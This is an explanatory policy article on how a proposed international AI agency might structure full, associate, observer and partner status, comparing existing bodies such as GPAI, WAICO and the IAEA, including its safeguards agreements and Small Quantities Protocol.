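# Associate, observer and partner status in an international AI agency

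## What it means to belong to an agency in part

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would set rules for advanced artificial intelligence and might also evaluate AI models or inspect the facilities where companies train them. None exists as of December 2026. If governments found one, its full members would have a vote in the governing organs and all the obligations of the founding treaty. Some states would probably not be full members, and the founders would have to decide what, if anything, to offer them.

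An agency that lets others belong in part usually offers them a tier, a formal status with its own rights and duties. An associate joins in most of the work and accepts some of the obligations, usually with no vote or a vote on only some matters. An observer may attend meetings and sometimes speak, but has no vote and few or no obligations. A partner stays outside the membership and cooperates under a programme or an individual agreement. What partnership involves varies a good deal between organisations.

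### How a state joins

States create an intergovernmental organisation by agreement and run it together. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new AI bodies, distinguishes formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), from small secretariats that support a single treaty and from loose coalitions such as the G7 and G20. Questions of status arise most clearly in a formal organisation, because its members must set out in writing who belongs and on what terms.

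The founding treaty normally sets the terms of admission, suspension and exit, along with members' rights and duties, as Annoni explains in *Membership*, a set of lecture slides on the law of international institutions. Founding states take part in the preparatory negotiations and do not apply for membership. States that join later apply under rules the founders wrote.

The United Nations is the standard example. Article 4 of its Charter opens membership to peace-loving states that accept the Charter's obligations and that the organisation judges able and willing to carry them out. The General Assembly admits an applicant on the recommendation of the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

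Two early disputes over admission to the UN went to the International Court of Justice. In 1948 the Court advised that a member voting on an applicant may not add conditions to those in Article 4 of the UN Charter, such as requiring that other states be admitted at the same time. In 1950 it advised that the General Assembly cannot admit a state without the Security Council's recommendation, even when a single veto is the only obstacle. The 1948 opinion restricts the grounds on which a member may refuse an applicant, but a permanent member that does not state its grounds can still block the application indefinitely.

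### What membership bundles together

Full membership is a package, and the parts are easy to overlook because they normally arrive together. At an AI agency they might look like this:

| Part of the package | What it could mean at an AI agency |
|---|---|
| Vote | A say in adopting rules, approving the budget and admitting new members |
| Voice | The right to speak, submit papers and propose agenda items |
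| Office | Eligibility for seats on the governing board and for senior posts |
| Information | Evaluation results, incident reports, warnings about particular models |
| Benefits | Technical help, training, perhaps access to compute (the specialised computing power that AI models need) |
| Dues | A yearly contribution to the budget |
| Obligations | Duties to regulate AI developers at home and to report on them |
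| Inspection | Declarations to the agency and access for its evaluators |

Even a full member can lose some rights of membership while keeping others. A UN member whose unpaid dues reach two years' worth of contributions remains a member but loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly is satisfied that the failure to pay was beyond that member's control. The United States lost its vote at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in a similar way. UNESCO's members admitted Palestine as a state in 2011, which triggered American laws that restrict payments, and the United States lost its vote because of the resulting arrears.

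In 1992, after four of Yugoslavia's republics had left, the General Assembly resolved that the federation could no longer take part in the Assembly's work. The UN's lawyers then concluded, as Annoni recounts, that its missions could continue, that it could still participate in the other organs, and that the Secretariat would keep flying the old flag. The result was an improvised tier of membership in which Yugoslavia could speak and receive information in some UN bodies but not in the Assembly.

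Lawyers have names for the forms of partial belonging that are set up deliberately. A full member has all the rights and obligations of membership and need not be a state. For example, the European Union is a full member of the World Trade Organization alongside its own member countries. Partial membership means full rights in one organ without membership of the parent organisation. Several European states that the UN had not yet admitted joined its Economic Commission for Europe in this way between 1954 and 1956. Associate membership is limited membership, usually for colonies, national liberation movements or states that cannot become full members. Annoni's example is the United States and Canada in the European Payments Union, a postwar scheme for settling trade debts within Europe. Affiliation is mostly for bodies that are not states. The World Tourism Organization opens it to associations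 and other groups active in tourism, which are represented collectively in its organs. Observer status usually goes to entities that cannot join because they are not states, such as the African Union at the UN.

Organisations do not use the names "associate", "observer" and "partner" consistently. "Associate" has covered both colonies and the United States. At the WHO, an associate member is a territory that does not conduct its own foreign relations; at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, it is a state that pays part of a full member's contribution. The UN's observers have included Switzerland, which chose not to join until 2002, and Palestine, whose bid for full membership the United States vetoed in 2024. "Partner" is not one of the lawyers' categories, although the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies,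 has several grades of it. A government weighing an offer of associate status therefore learns very little from the title and has to check line by line which parts of the package are included.

### What an AI agency would do

How much a state loses by holding only part of the package depends on what the agency is for, and its proposers do not agree on that. *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals and groups them under seven functions:

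- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- joint research
- distributing benefits or access

Mulgan and others make one of the more modest proposals, a Global AI Observatory that would keep a standard database of incidents and a registry of important AI systems, offer governments model laws and publish an annual report. A state outside it could still read the report. Membership matters more in a body that enforces restrictions, since a state outside it may escape inspection altogether, and in one that distributes benefits, since non-members can be left with nothing.

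Most people who propose an AI agency argue from existing organisations, and three come up often. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and also uses declarations, accounting and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that no state diverts nuclear material to weapons. People who want an AI agency to combine help with control cite this double mandate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets common standards that national aviation authorities apply, so it appeals to those who would leave day-to-day regulation with governments. CERN is the model for joint research because its members pool money for machines that few could afford alone. The IAEA needs access to its members' facilities, ICAO needs competent national regulators, and CERN mainly needs money and scientists, so a membership tier that works well at one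 may make no sense at another.

According to the review, small clubs such as the G7 and the OECD can often move faster than universal bodies because their members already agree on a good deal. This gives founders a reason to keep full membership narrow and put everyone else in a lower tier. The argument for broader membership is that AI developed in one country can do harm in another, which is also the reason for having an international agency.

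Whether governments will create a new institution is uncertain. *International AI Institutions* itself warns that states have tended to stretch existing rules or adapt existing bodies rather than create new ones, and that American policy has been shifting from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Political interest in AI has grown quickly. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). That September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most advanced models) and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

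The most prominent call since then came on 23 November 2026 at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and the government of Barbados held. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states "to develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight. The quotation is from an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) gives the same deadline.

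The UN's own news service, in a story reprinted by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), reported a softer request: Guterres called on states to "begin discussions" on a framework, without setting a date. He may well have said both that day. The difference is large for anyone planning membership rules, since states could meet the softer request by holding a meeting, without agreeing on a framework by November 2027.

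Neither version mentions an agency. The framework on the UN's list would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country put these into practice. Guterres left open whether a new organisation, an existing one or a network of national institutes would do the evaluating. He repeated the call to the Security Council the next day and named aviation and nuclear energy among the technologies that people trust because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

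There are good reasons to doubt that an international AI agency will be created. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and as of late November the UN had not chosen his successor. AFP described international regulation of AI as little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for the lead, and judged American regulators unlikely to intervene. The UN already has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel on AI, which give states a forum and a common body of evidence, but neither is an agency that could carry out inspections.

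### Why a state might stay outside

Article 4 of the UN Charter is a convenient guide to who would be missing from the full membership of an AI agency. A UN applicant must be able and willing to carry out the obligations of membership, and it must win the vote on its admission. A state can fail to meet any of these conditions.

A state may lack frontier capability, the ability to train or run models at or near the most advanced level. Very few countries have it, and Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lies with two countries and a limited number of companies. Many governments have also had little part in discussions of AI governance. In 2024 the UN counted 118 member states, mostly in the Global South, that belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, and only seven that belonged to all of them, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's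 Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. States that lack frontier capability or have been left out of these initiatives may still be able to be full members. A country with no frontier developers can easily agree to inspections of them, but it may lack the money for dues or officials who can follow a technical argument in committee.

A state that stays out because it rejects the obligations is more worrying than one that stays out for other reasons, because a state that refuses inspection is likely to have AI work worth inspecting. If every country except the United States and China joined, the agency's rules would cover very little frontier AI.

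The existing members may also refuse an applicant. A rival, a state under sanctions or a territory whose statehood is in dispute can be able and willing to join and still fail to get the votes, as Palestine has at the UN. Admitting such an applicant can also cost the agency money, as when UNESCO admitted Palestine and lost its American contributions. The reasons can also combine, since a government that expects to be refused has little incentive to accept obligations in advance.

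Tiers are meant to give all of these states some place in the agency, but whether they do remains an open question. An associate seat might draw in a government that would otherwise have stayed away, but it might equally let a government that would have accepted every obligation take on only a few.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Bridgetown summit that small states often get no chance to comment on rules that affect them. At the same event, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued by video that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government had signed. A state in that position is a rule-taker, bound in law or in practice by rules on which it had no vote. A status below full membership could be its first step towards a vote or could permanently keep it from getting one.

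## What AI bodies now offer states outside the core

A state that an AI agency refused to admit as a full member could join another body instead. Several bodies already bring governments together on AI, and some would give a country with no frontier AI a better title than "associate". Anyone drafting an agency's membership rules needs to know what these bodies offer, because governments will compare it with the agency's own terms.

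| Body | What it does | Who is in it | What an outside state can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | Policy analysis and joint projects on responsible AI | 46 countries and the EU | Full member, or observer if every member agrees |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Holds discussions among governments and others | Open to all UN members | Every UN member can already attend |
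| Hiroshima Process Friends Group | Supports AI principles that the G7 wrote | 49 countries and regions at its launch in 2024 | Friend |
| Pax Silica | Coordinates the supply chains behind AI | 25 signatories | Signatory, or sometimes a guest |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Shares methods for testing advanced models | Nine countries and the EU at its first meeting | No formal lower tier |
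| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Promotes cooperation, common standards and training | 38 founding members | Full member |

### Equal membership in GPAI

GPAI began in 2020 as a partnership of 14 countries and the European Union, and the OECD hosted its secretariat. The hosting agreement was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed. The members then had to choose between a secretariat outside the OECD and a merger with the OECD's own work on AI, according to the merger's concept note (GPAI, 2024). They chose to merge, and the new partnership started in July 2024 under the GPAI name.

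The merger could easily have produced two classes of member, because it brought together all 38 OECD countries and GPAI members outside the OECD. Eight of the 46 countries on the current list are not in the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. To prevent a split, the members agreed to take part "on an equal footing", which GPAI defined as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect" of how the partnership operates. This covers the work programme, the choice of new members and observers, and every other decision. GPAI was also arranging for nationals of all its members to be eligible for secretariat jobs.

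GPAI's members are equal only within the partnership, however. GPAI works under the OECD's rules of procedure, including its budgeting rules, and only OECD members can change them. Countries outside the OECD can lead GPAI, as India did as chair in 2024 and Serbia was due to do as co-chair in 2025, but they have no vote on those rules.

The Plenary, which meets twice a year, takes decisions by consensus. A Council of ministers gives it general direction, and a smaller Steering Group prepares its business but decides nothing. New members need the consent of all the existing ones, so a single government can keep an applicant out. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* gives three conditions that a country must meet when it joins and go on meeting afterwards:

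- It adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI, a set of principles from 2019.
- It plays an active part in advancing responsible AI grounded in human rights, at home and abroad.
- It can nominate experts who know enough about AI to inform the work.

It must also pay EUR 20,000 a year, which almost any government could afford. The third condition may be harder for a small country, whose few AI specialists are probably busy already. Senegal is still the only African member.

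Observers can speak in the Plenary but have no part in its decisions. Most represent business, civil society, trade unions, technical experts or one of three research centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo, rather than states. Another country can attend as an observer if the Plenary agrees by consensus, and the Council can invite ministers from selected countries to discuss a particular subject. A country that has applied to join may also receive invitations to meetings while the members consider its application.

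The 2024 concept note also gives the non-state groups places on the Steering Group, where they can propose agenda items, but reserves none for observer countries. A trade union representative can therefore have more influence over what GPAI discusses than an observer government.

GPAI can treat its members equally because it requires little of them. They produce reports and guidance, and none has to let inspectors into a data centre. An agency with inspection powers would find it harder to give every state the same vote regardless of what each had to submit to.

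### Forums and declarations

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the most open of the current AI bodies. All UN members can attend on the same terms, and companies, academics and civil society groups can also take part. These terms are set out in UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, which also set up the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026.

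The Dialogue has no lower tier because its participants don't vote on binding rules, so there is no decision-making power to reserve for a core group. A small state is formally equal to the United States, and neither can compel the other to act. A guaranteed chance to speak is still worth having for the many governments outside the main AI initiatives, though it gives them no power over what the frontier states do next.

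The Hiroshima AI Process is an initiative of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, G7 members agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Japan launched the Friends Group in May 2024 for governments that support the process. The friends did not negotiate the original texts and have no vote in the G7. The group is a good example of a partner circle, in which a few states write the text and a larger number support it. Friends are rule-takers only in a weak sense, because they take on no binding obligations and can legally ignore the code.

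Pax Silica is closer to an economic alliance, led by the United States and focused on the supply of AI inputs such as chips, minerals and energy. The United States founded it in December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

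Some governments took part in Pax Silica without signing. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the launch summit as participants, while Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD contributed as guests. The Emirates signed in January 2026. This required no associate tier or rule on promotion, because the organisers could invite whomever they found useful and let them sign when both sides were ready. That flexibility suits a political declaration but would be harder to defend in a treaty body, where a state that had waited years for admission would want to know why another had been admitted within a month.

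### A proposal for tiers in the institutes' network

Researchers have worked out a full set of membership tiers for only one existing AI body, the network of AI safety institutes. These institutes are government bodies, usually technical ones, that test advanced models and study their risks. Governments agreed to link their institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and ten members prepared to meet in San Francisco that November: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but took part only through the EU.

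Shortly before the meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three kinds of member. The paper was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Responsibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an AI safety institute or an equivalent national body | Vote on network decisions, lead working groups, use all shared resources | Take part in all activities, lead working groups, help run the network |
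| Associate member | Countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning | Join working groups, use some shared resources, follow decisions without a vote | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
| Observer member | Other countries, international organisations, academic institutions and companies with relevant expertise | Join particular working groups or projects, use some resources | Give expert advice, join project groups, support public engagement |

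The aim was to bring in more countries without slowing the technical work. Adan and colleagues argued that a larger network would have more money and legitimacy and would make national standards less likely to diverge. But newcomers might have less expertise or weaker cybersecurity, and existing members might not want to work closely with a rival. They also mentioned that several states could share a regional institute. This would include those states without creating a lower tier, and each would not have to build its own institute to get a seat.

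Their associate tier combines two purposes that conflict, and the shared label hides this from outsiders. Some associates are countries still building up their expertise, which can hope to qualify as core members by founding an institute. Others do serious safety work, but the core members do not trust them, whether because of weak cybersecurity or for geopolitical reasons. These countries may already have an institute, and better research on AI safety will not remove the political reason for their lower status.

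The observer tier is also less clear than it looks in the table. The criteria include "other countries", but the accompanying explanation opens the tier to "actors other than countries" and then lists representatives of governments with no active safety work as one example. A treaty would have to define who qualifies, even though a think tank's proposal can leave this open.

China was the difficult case because it was important to frontier AI and had shown some willingness to cooperate on safety, but the United States had raised concerns about how it might misuse the technology. Adan and colleagues offered two ways to include it. The first was to make China an associate, which would let members work with it where their interests matched and leave it out of other discussions. Britain had done something similar at its 2023 Bletchley Park summit, inviting Chinese officials to some meetings but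 not others.

The second was to exclude the Chinese government but admit particular Chinese institutions or people as observers. The candidates included the scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, the policy scholars Xue Lan and Qiqi Gao, and a centre for AI governance at Tsinghua University. They also included the Shanghai AI Lab, which the Chinese government backs, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The academy belongs to a government ministry, so admitting it would have come close to admitting the state. For such participants, the proposal favoured working groups with a single project and an end date, so that cooperation that went badly would end with the project.

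AI companies would also be observers, but only in working groups that needed their expertise. A group setting the network's priorities might exclude them. The network could admit only companies that had kept their existing safety commitments to governments, making observer status a small reward for good conduct.

Core members would not have had access to everything, despite the promise of "all shared resources". Adan and colleagues thought that methods for evaluating national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. They advised against giving the whole network access to companies' unreleased models, partly because the information might be too sensitive even for some core members. Kenya would have had the same vote as the United States but much less access to shared resources. Britain and the United States would also probably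 have held permanent places on the secretariat, with perhaps one to three other core members rotating through.

Funding was the least developed part. Contributions could be voluntary at first, and later set by a formula based on something like national income if the network became more formal. A joint fund could help members that couldn't pay for their own participation.

The network did not adopt these tiers. Its members agreed on a joint mission statement in San Francisco and remained a single group. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The tiers may have been too much structure for such a loose network. The proposal described it as more of a gathering than an organisation, with no formal procedure for determining eligibility or making decisions. The network also seldom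 votes, so withholding a vote from associates would make little difference.

### Full membership in Shanghai

Unlike the other bodies, WAICO has its own founding treaty. Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation on AI and its global governance. Guterres attended the ceremony, as did representatives of countries that did not sign.

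The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, together with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Two weeks later, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By mid-August the agreement had 38 signatories.

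China counts all 38 states as founding members, including those that missed the ceremony. A foreign ministry spokesman used that figure on 9 November and invited more states to join (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). China gives up nothing by granting founding-member status, which is more attractive than "associate", and a government that hesitated for two weeks lost no standing.

Signing the agreement is only the first step. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, before any other signatory. *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Kazakov, 2026) reports that Russia's government accepted it later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing. In November, China still described WAICO as an organisation in preparation, so its members have yet to show how they will use their votes.

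The matters they will vote on are also rather vague. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a grouping of mostly post-Soviet states, lists three main functions for WAICO in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together, and supporting open-source software. China adds practical cooperation and training for the Global South. None of the published aims involves evaluating frontier models or inspecting the places where companies train them. WAICO is the closest existing body to an international AI agency, but on this evidence it resembles a standards and development body much more than it does the IAEA.

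It is unclear whether WAICO has lower tiers of its own. The official announcements and press reports do not include the text of the agreement or mention associates or observers. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) carries the Chinese legislature's decision to ratify, which approves the agreement without setting out its terms. The voting rules, dues and conditions for later entrants are also unclear. For now China is offering full membership to almost any state that will sign, so WAICO has little use for an associate tier.

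### Competing for members

The memberships of these bodies overlap. Brazil and Serbia are founding members of WAICO and full members of GPAI, which also includes the United States. The Next Web reports that WAICO's membership also overlaps with the signatories of Pax Silica, but it does not name a country that belongs to both.

Some American officials want countries to join fewer AI initiatives. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a US-backed AI Opportunity Statement. The State Department then drafted a letter warning the signatories against "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft does not mention China or WAICO, but The Next Web had little doubt that it was aimed at them. The letter was undated and still unsent in mid-August, so it is better evidence of what some officials wanted than of American policy.

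China has built its appeal around the same grievance that lower-tier status might provoke. At the July summit Xi Jinping said that no single country should monopolise AI, and a Chinese paper submitted to the UN that month defended "digital sovereignty", each state's right to choose its own path in digital technology. This principle will attract governments that resent rules written in Washington or Brussels, as well as those that want no inspectors, since an organisation founded on it is unlikely to send any.

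A future agency might offer such a government an associate seat with no vote. Before WAICO existed, the alternative would have been no seat at all, so almost any useful benefit would have made the offer worth taking. Now the government can join WAICO in Shanghai as a founding member. If it took the associate seat, its ministers would have to explain at home why they had accepted a junior place in one organisation when another had offered them an equal one.

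WAICO's offer of a vote competes with an associate seat in the agency only if a state cannot accept both. If it can, the government should take the associate seat whenever its benefits outweigh its duties. A small foreign ministry may struggle to staff two sets of meetings, but that is only an inconvenience. A place in WAICO mostly strengthens the government's bargaining position, because a threat to stay out of the agency is more believable when the state already belongs to another body.

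If the state has to choose, it must compare everything each body offers, because its membership title matters less than the benefits that come with it. Almost all the frontier developers are in the United States and China. WAICO can offer a vote and Chinese technology, and Chinese state media have reported a promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries. It probably cannot offer warnings about unreleased American models, but an agency with American backing might. For some states, an associate seat with those warnings would be worth more than a vote on technical standards, while a seat with only newsletters and permission to attend meetings would be worth less than what WAICO offers.

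The rival offer has changed China's own position most. When Adan and colleagues suggested making China an associate in 2024, the alternative was to stay outside the institutes' network. China now hosts an organisation with 38 founding members, and an associate seat beneath an American-led core would look like a demotion. Adan and colleagues' other suggestion, to admit Chinese scientists and research institutes as observers, holds up better now because it does not ask Beijing to accept a lower rank.

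An agency could try to protect its lower tiers by making associates promise not to join WAICO. Brazil or Serbia would then have to give up a full seat in Shanghai for one without a vote. Countries that depend heavily on American chips might agree. Most others would have good reason to refuse, and if they did, the agency would have fewer associates than it would without the condition.

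## Which states need a separate status, and which only need lighter duties

A government that can join WAICO as a founding member will want to know why an AI agency offers it a lesser status. A separate arrangement is necessary if the government refuses the agency's main obligations or the existing members refuse to admit it. Having no frontier AI is a much weaker reason for one, because the drafter can admit such a state as a full member and apply the heaviest duties only to states with the activity those duties regulate.

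With scaled duties, the treaty could, for example, oblige every member to let the agency's evaluators test any model above a certain level of capability. A member with no such model would have the same duty but nothing to submit.

The arrangement is useful if the country later acquires frontier capability, because it has already ratified the duties and they take effect without a new negotiation. An associate that had accepted only light obligations could refuse the rest just when they began to matter, and by then its AI industry would be urging it to refuse.

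### Objections to giving everyone a vote

Frontier states would have a serious complaint about this, because if every member has one vote, states that bear few duties can outvote those that bear nearly all of them.

Oxford researchers counted 132 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres) with AI chips, spread over 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. If all 193 UN members joined the agency, the 160 without such a cluster would hold 83% of the votes, enough for a two-thirds majority on their own. The count covers only public cloud services and leaves out machines that companies and governments run for themselves. Even with those included, the countries with AI clusters could block a two-thirds vote only if there were about twice as many of them.

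A majority like that could order inspections that none of its members would host, or spend most of the budget on compute and training for its own members. The United States and China would foresee this and might stay out, or agree only to an agency too weak for the votes to matter.

The other states would still have to pay dues, report on the chips they import and pass laws on AI at home. A dangerous model could also harm their citizens as easily as it could harm Americans, so a small state that votes for strict inspections abroad may simply want protection. That is a good argument for giving it a vote, but it gives frontier states no reason to join.

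A large membership can also slow decisions, though the voting rule probably matters more than the number of members. Under a consensus rule like GPAI's, each new member can block a decision. A body that votes by majority and leaves routine decisions to a smaller board can have far more members and still make decisions.

### Membership and power at the IAEA

The IAEA has had both problems since 1957. Its Statute requires applicants to be able and willing to carry out the obligations of membership, but doesn't require them to have a nuclear industry. The members listed in the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013) include the Holy See, Monaco, Palau and the Marshall Islands, none of which has a reactor. Each of them has one vote in the General Conference, the same as the United States.

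At the International Atomic Energy Agency, a 35-member Board of Governors holds much of the power. The Board approves safeguards agreements and decides what to do when a state breaks one. Under the Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, then adds the most advanced state from each region that the ten leave out. In practice this fills 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms and shares those seats among the regions.

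States with large nuclear industries therefore sit on the Board almost permanently, while small states take turns. This creates a kind of inner tier, but it differs from associate status in two ways that matter to a small state. First, every member can stand for election to the Board. Second, a designated seat depends on a state's technology, so a state can in principle earn one, unlike a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, which is reserved for five named states.

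The elected members also have real votes. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to tell Iran to account for its enriched uranium and let inspectors check it (ExchangeMonitor, *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure*, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution, and any of them could have blocked it under a consensus rule.

The IAEA's large membership does slow changes to its own treaty. In 1999 the members approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but two-thirds of them must ratify it before it takes effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* records Senegal's ratification in April 2026, and the Board still had 35 members that June. A drafter who expects a large membership should keep anything that will quickly become outdated, such as a compute threshold,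 out of the treaty's main text and let the board revise it.

An AI agency could copy the IAEA's rule on designated seats, and it would probably have to offer the United States and China similar seats. But the states with the most to inspect would then help decide who gets inspected. At the IAEA, elected members outnumber designated ones by 22 to 13, which limits the designated members' influence.

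A state that does not want to join the IAEA can send observers to the General Conference, where they have no vote. The IAEA has no associate tier and has never needed one to include countries with little or no nuclear activity.

### Safeguards without membership

The IAEA can admit members readily, partly because its inspections don't depend on membership. They rest on separate safeguards agreements between the IAEA and each state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires most of these agreements. Under the treaty, every party except five recognised nuclear powers gives up nuclear weapons.

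A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. It is the standard type for states without nuclear weapons, and 182 states had one in 2024, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA). Most of these states have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information, including information about research that involves no nuclear material.

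An item-specific agreement covers only the material, equipment or facilities it names. Energy Jobline (2025) reports that India, Israel and Pakistan have such agreements. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the underlying rules, which date from 1965, before the NPT existed.

The five recognised nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have voluntary offer agreements. Each opens some civilian facilities to the IAEA, which applies safeguards at the ones it selects. Nuclear Engineering International notes that the IAEA does not have access to all their nuclear facilities. According to the JAEA, the selected facilities totalled ten across the five countries in 2024. Worldwide, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites that year.

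At the IAEA, duties grow with the amount of nuclear material a state has, but only among states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The countries with the largest arsenals have some of the lightest inspections. If an AI agency settled for voluntary offers from the United States and China, it would fully inspect countries that have a little compute but only selectively inspect the two that have most of it.

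Safeguards agreements are separate from IAEA membership, so a state can be under safeguards without belonging to the agency. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023) shows that Antigua and Barbuda has had a comprehensive agreement since 1996 and Andorra since 2010. Neither was on the IAEA's 2013 list of members. That list included India, Israel and Pakistan as full members, although inspectors could see only part of their nuclear work.

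An AI agency could likewise separate membership from inspection. A country that did not want to pay dues or attend meetings could still sign an inspection agreement. The risk is that a state could join and vote without ever signing one. Drafters can prevent this by making the agreement a condition of membership and varying its requirements by state.

### How the Small Quantities Protocol works

The IAEA lightens duties for states with little or no nuclear material through the Small Quantities Protocol, an addition to their comprehensive safeguards agreements. The protocol suspends most of the agreement's detailed procedures for as long as the state's nuclear holdings stay small. As of 30 June 2025, 99 states had a protocol in operation, about half of the 191 with safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency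 Safeguards* (2025).

To qualify, a state must stay within all of these limits:

- 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the uranium weighted as explained below
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium and the less depleted grades of depleted uranium
- 20 tonnes of the most depleted uranium
- 20 tonnes of thorium

The first limit weights material by how useful it would be in a weapon. Plutonium counts at its full weight. For uranium, the weight depends on the enrichment, *e*, which is the share of the isotopes that sustain a chain reaction. At 20% enrichment or more, *w* kilograms of uranium count as *w* × *e*. Below 20%, they count as *w* × 5*e*². Five kilograms at 20% therefore use up the whole allowance, and so do 80 kilograms at 5%, a level typical of power station fuel. The two formulas give the same result at 20%, so a state gains nothing by staying just below it.

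The state must also have no nuclear facility, such as a reactor or an enrichment plant. Under the IAEA's original protocol of 1974, a state lost its exemption when it had nuclear material in a facility, but under the revised text of 2005, it loses the exemption when it decides to build one.

| Duty | Original protocol (1974) | Revised protocol (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a national system to account for nuclear material | Applies | Applies |
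| Report imports and exports | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Give the IAEA an initial report on all nuclear material | Suspended | Due within 30 days of the end of the month when the protocol takes effect |
| Report material in places such as hospitals and factories | Suspended | Applies, with regular updates |
| Give notice of a new facility | 180 days before nuclear material arrives | As soon as the government decides to build or authorise it |
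| Accept inspections | Suspended | Inspectors may check the initial report and make special inspections; routine inspections stay suspended |

Some duties apply under either version, above all the promise not to divert nuclear material to weapons.

The original protocol had an obvious flaw. A state qualified by having very little nuclear material, but it did not have to report how much it had, and inspectors could not go and check. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that the IAEA would agree to a protocol if it had no information casting doubt on the state's eligibility. Most of these states probably were eligible, but the IAEA had no means of finding the exceptions.

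In September 2005 the Board of Governors called the protocol a weakness in the safeguards system and decided to approve only the revised text from then on (IAEA, *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements*, 2006). The Board could not change protocols already in force on its own, because each was an agreement between the IAEA and one state. Each state had to accept the change by an exchange of letters.

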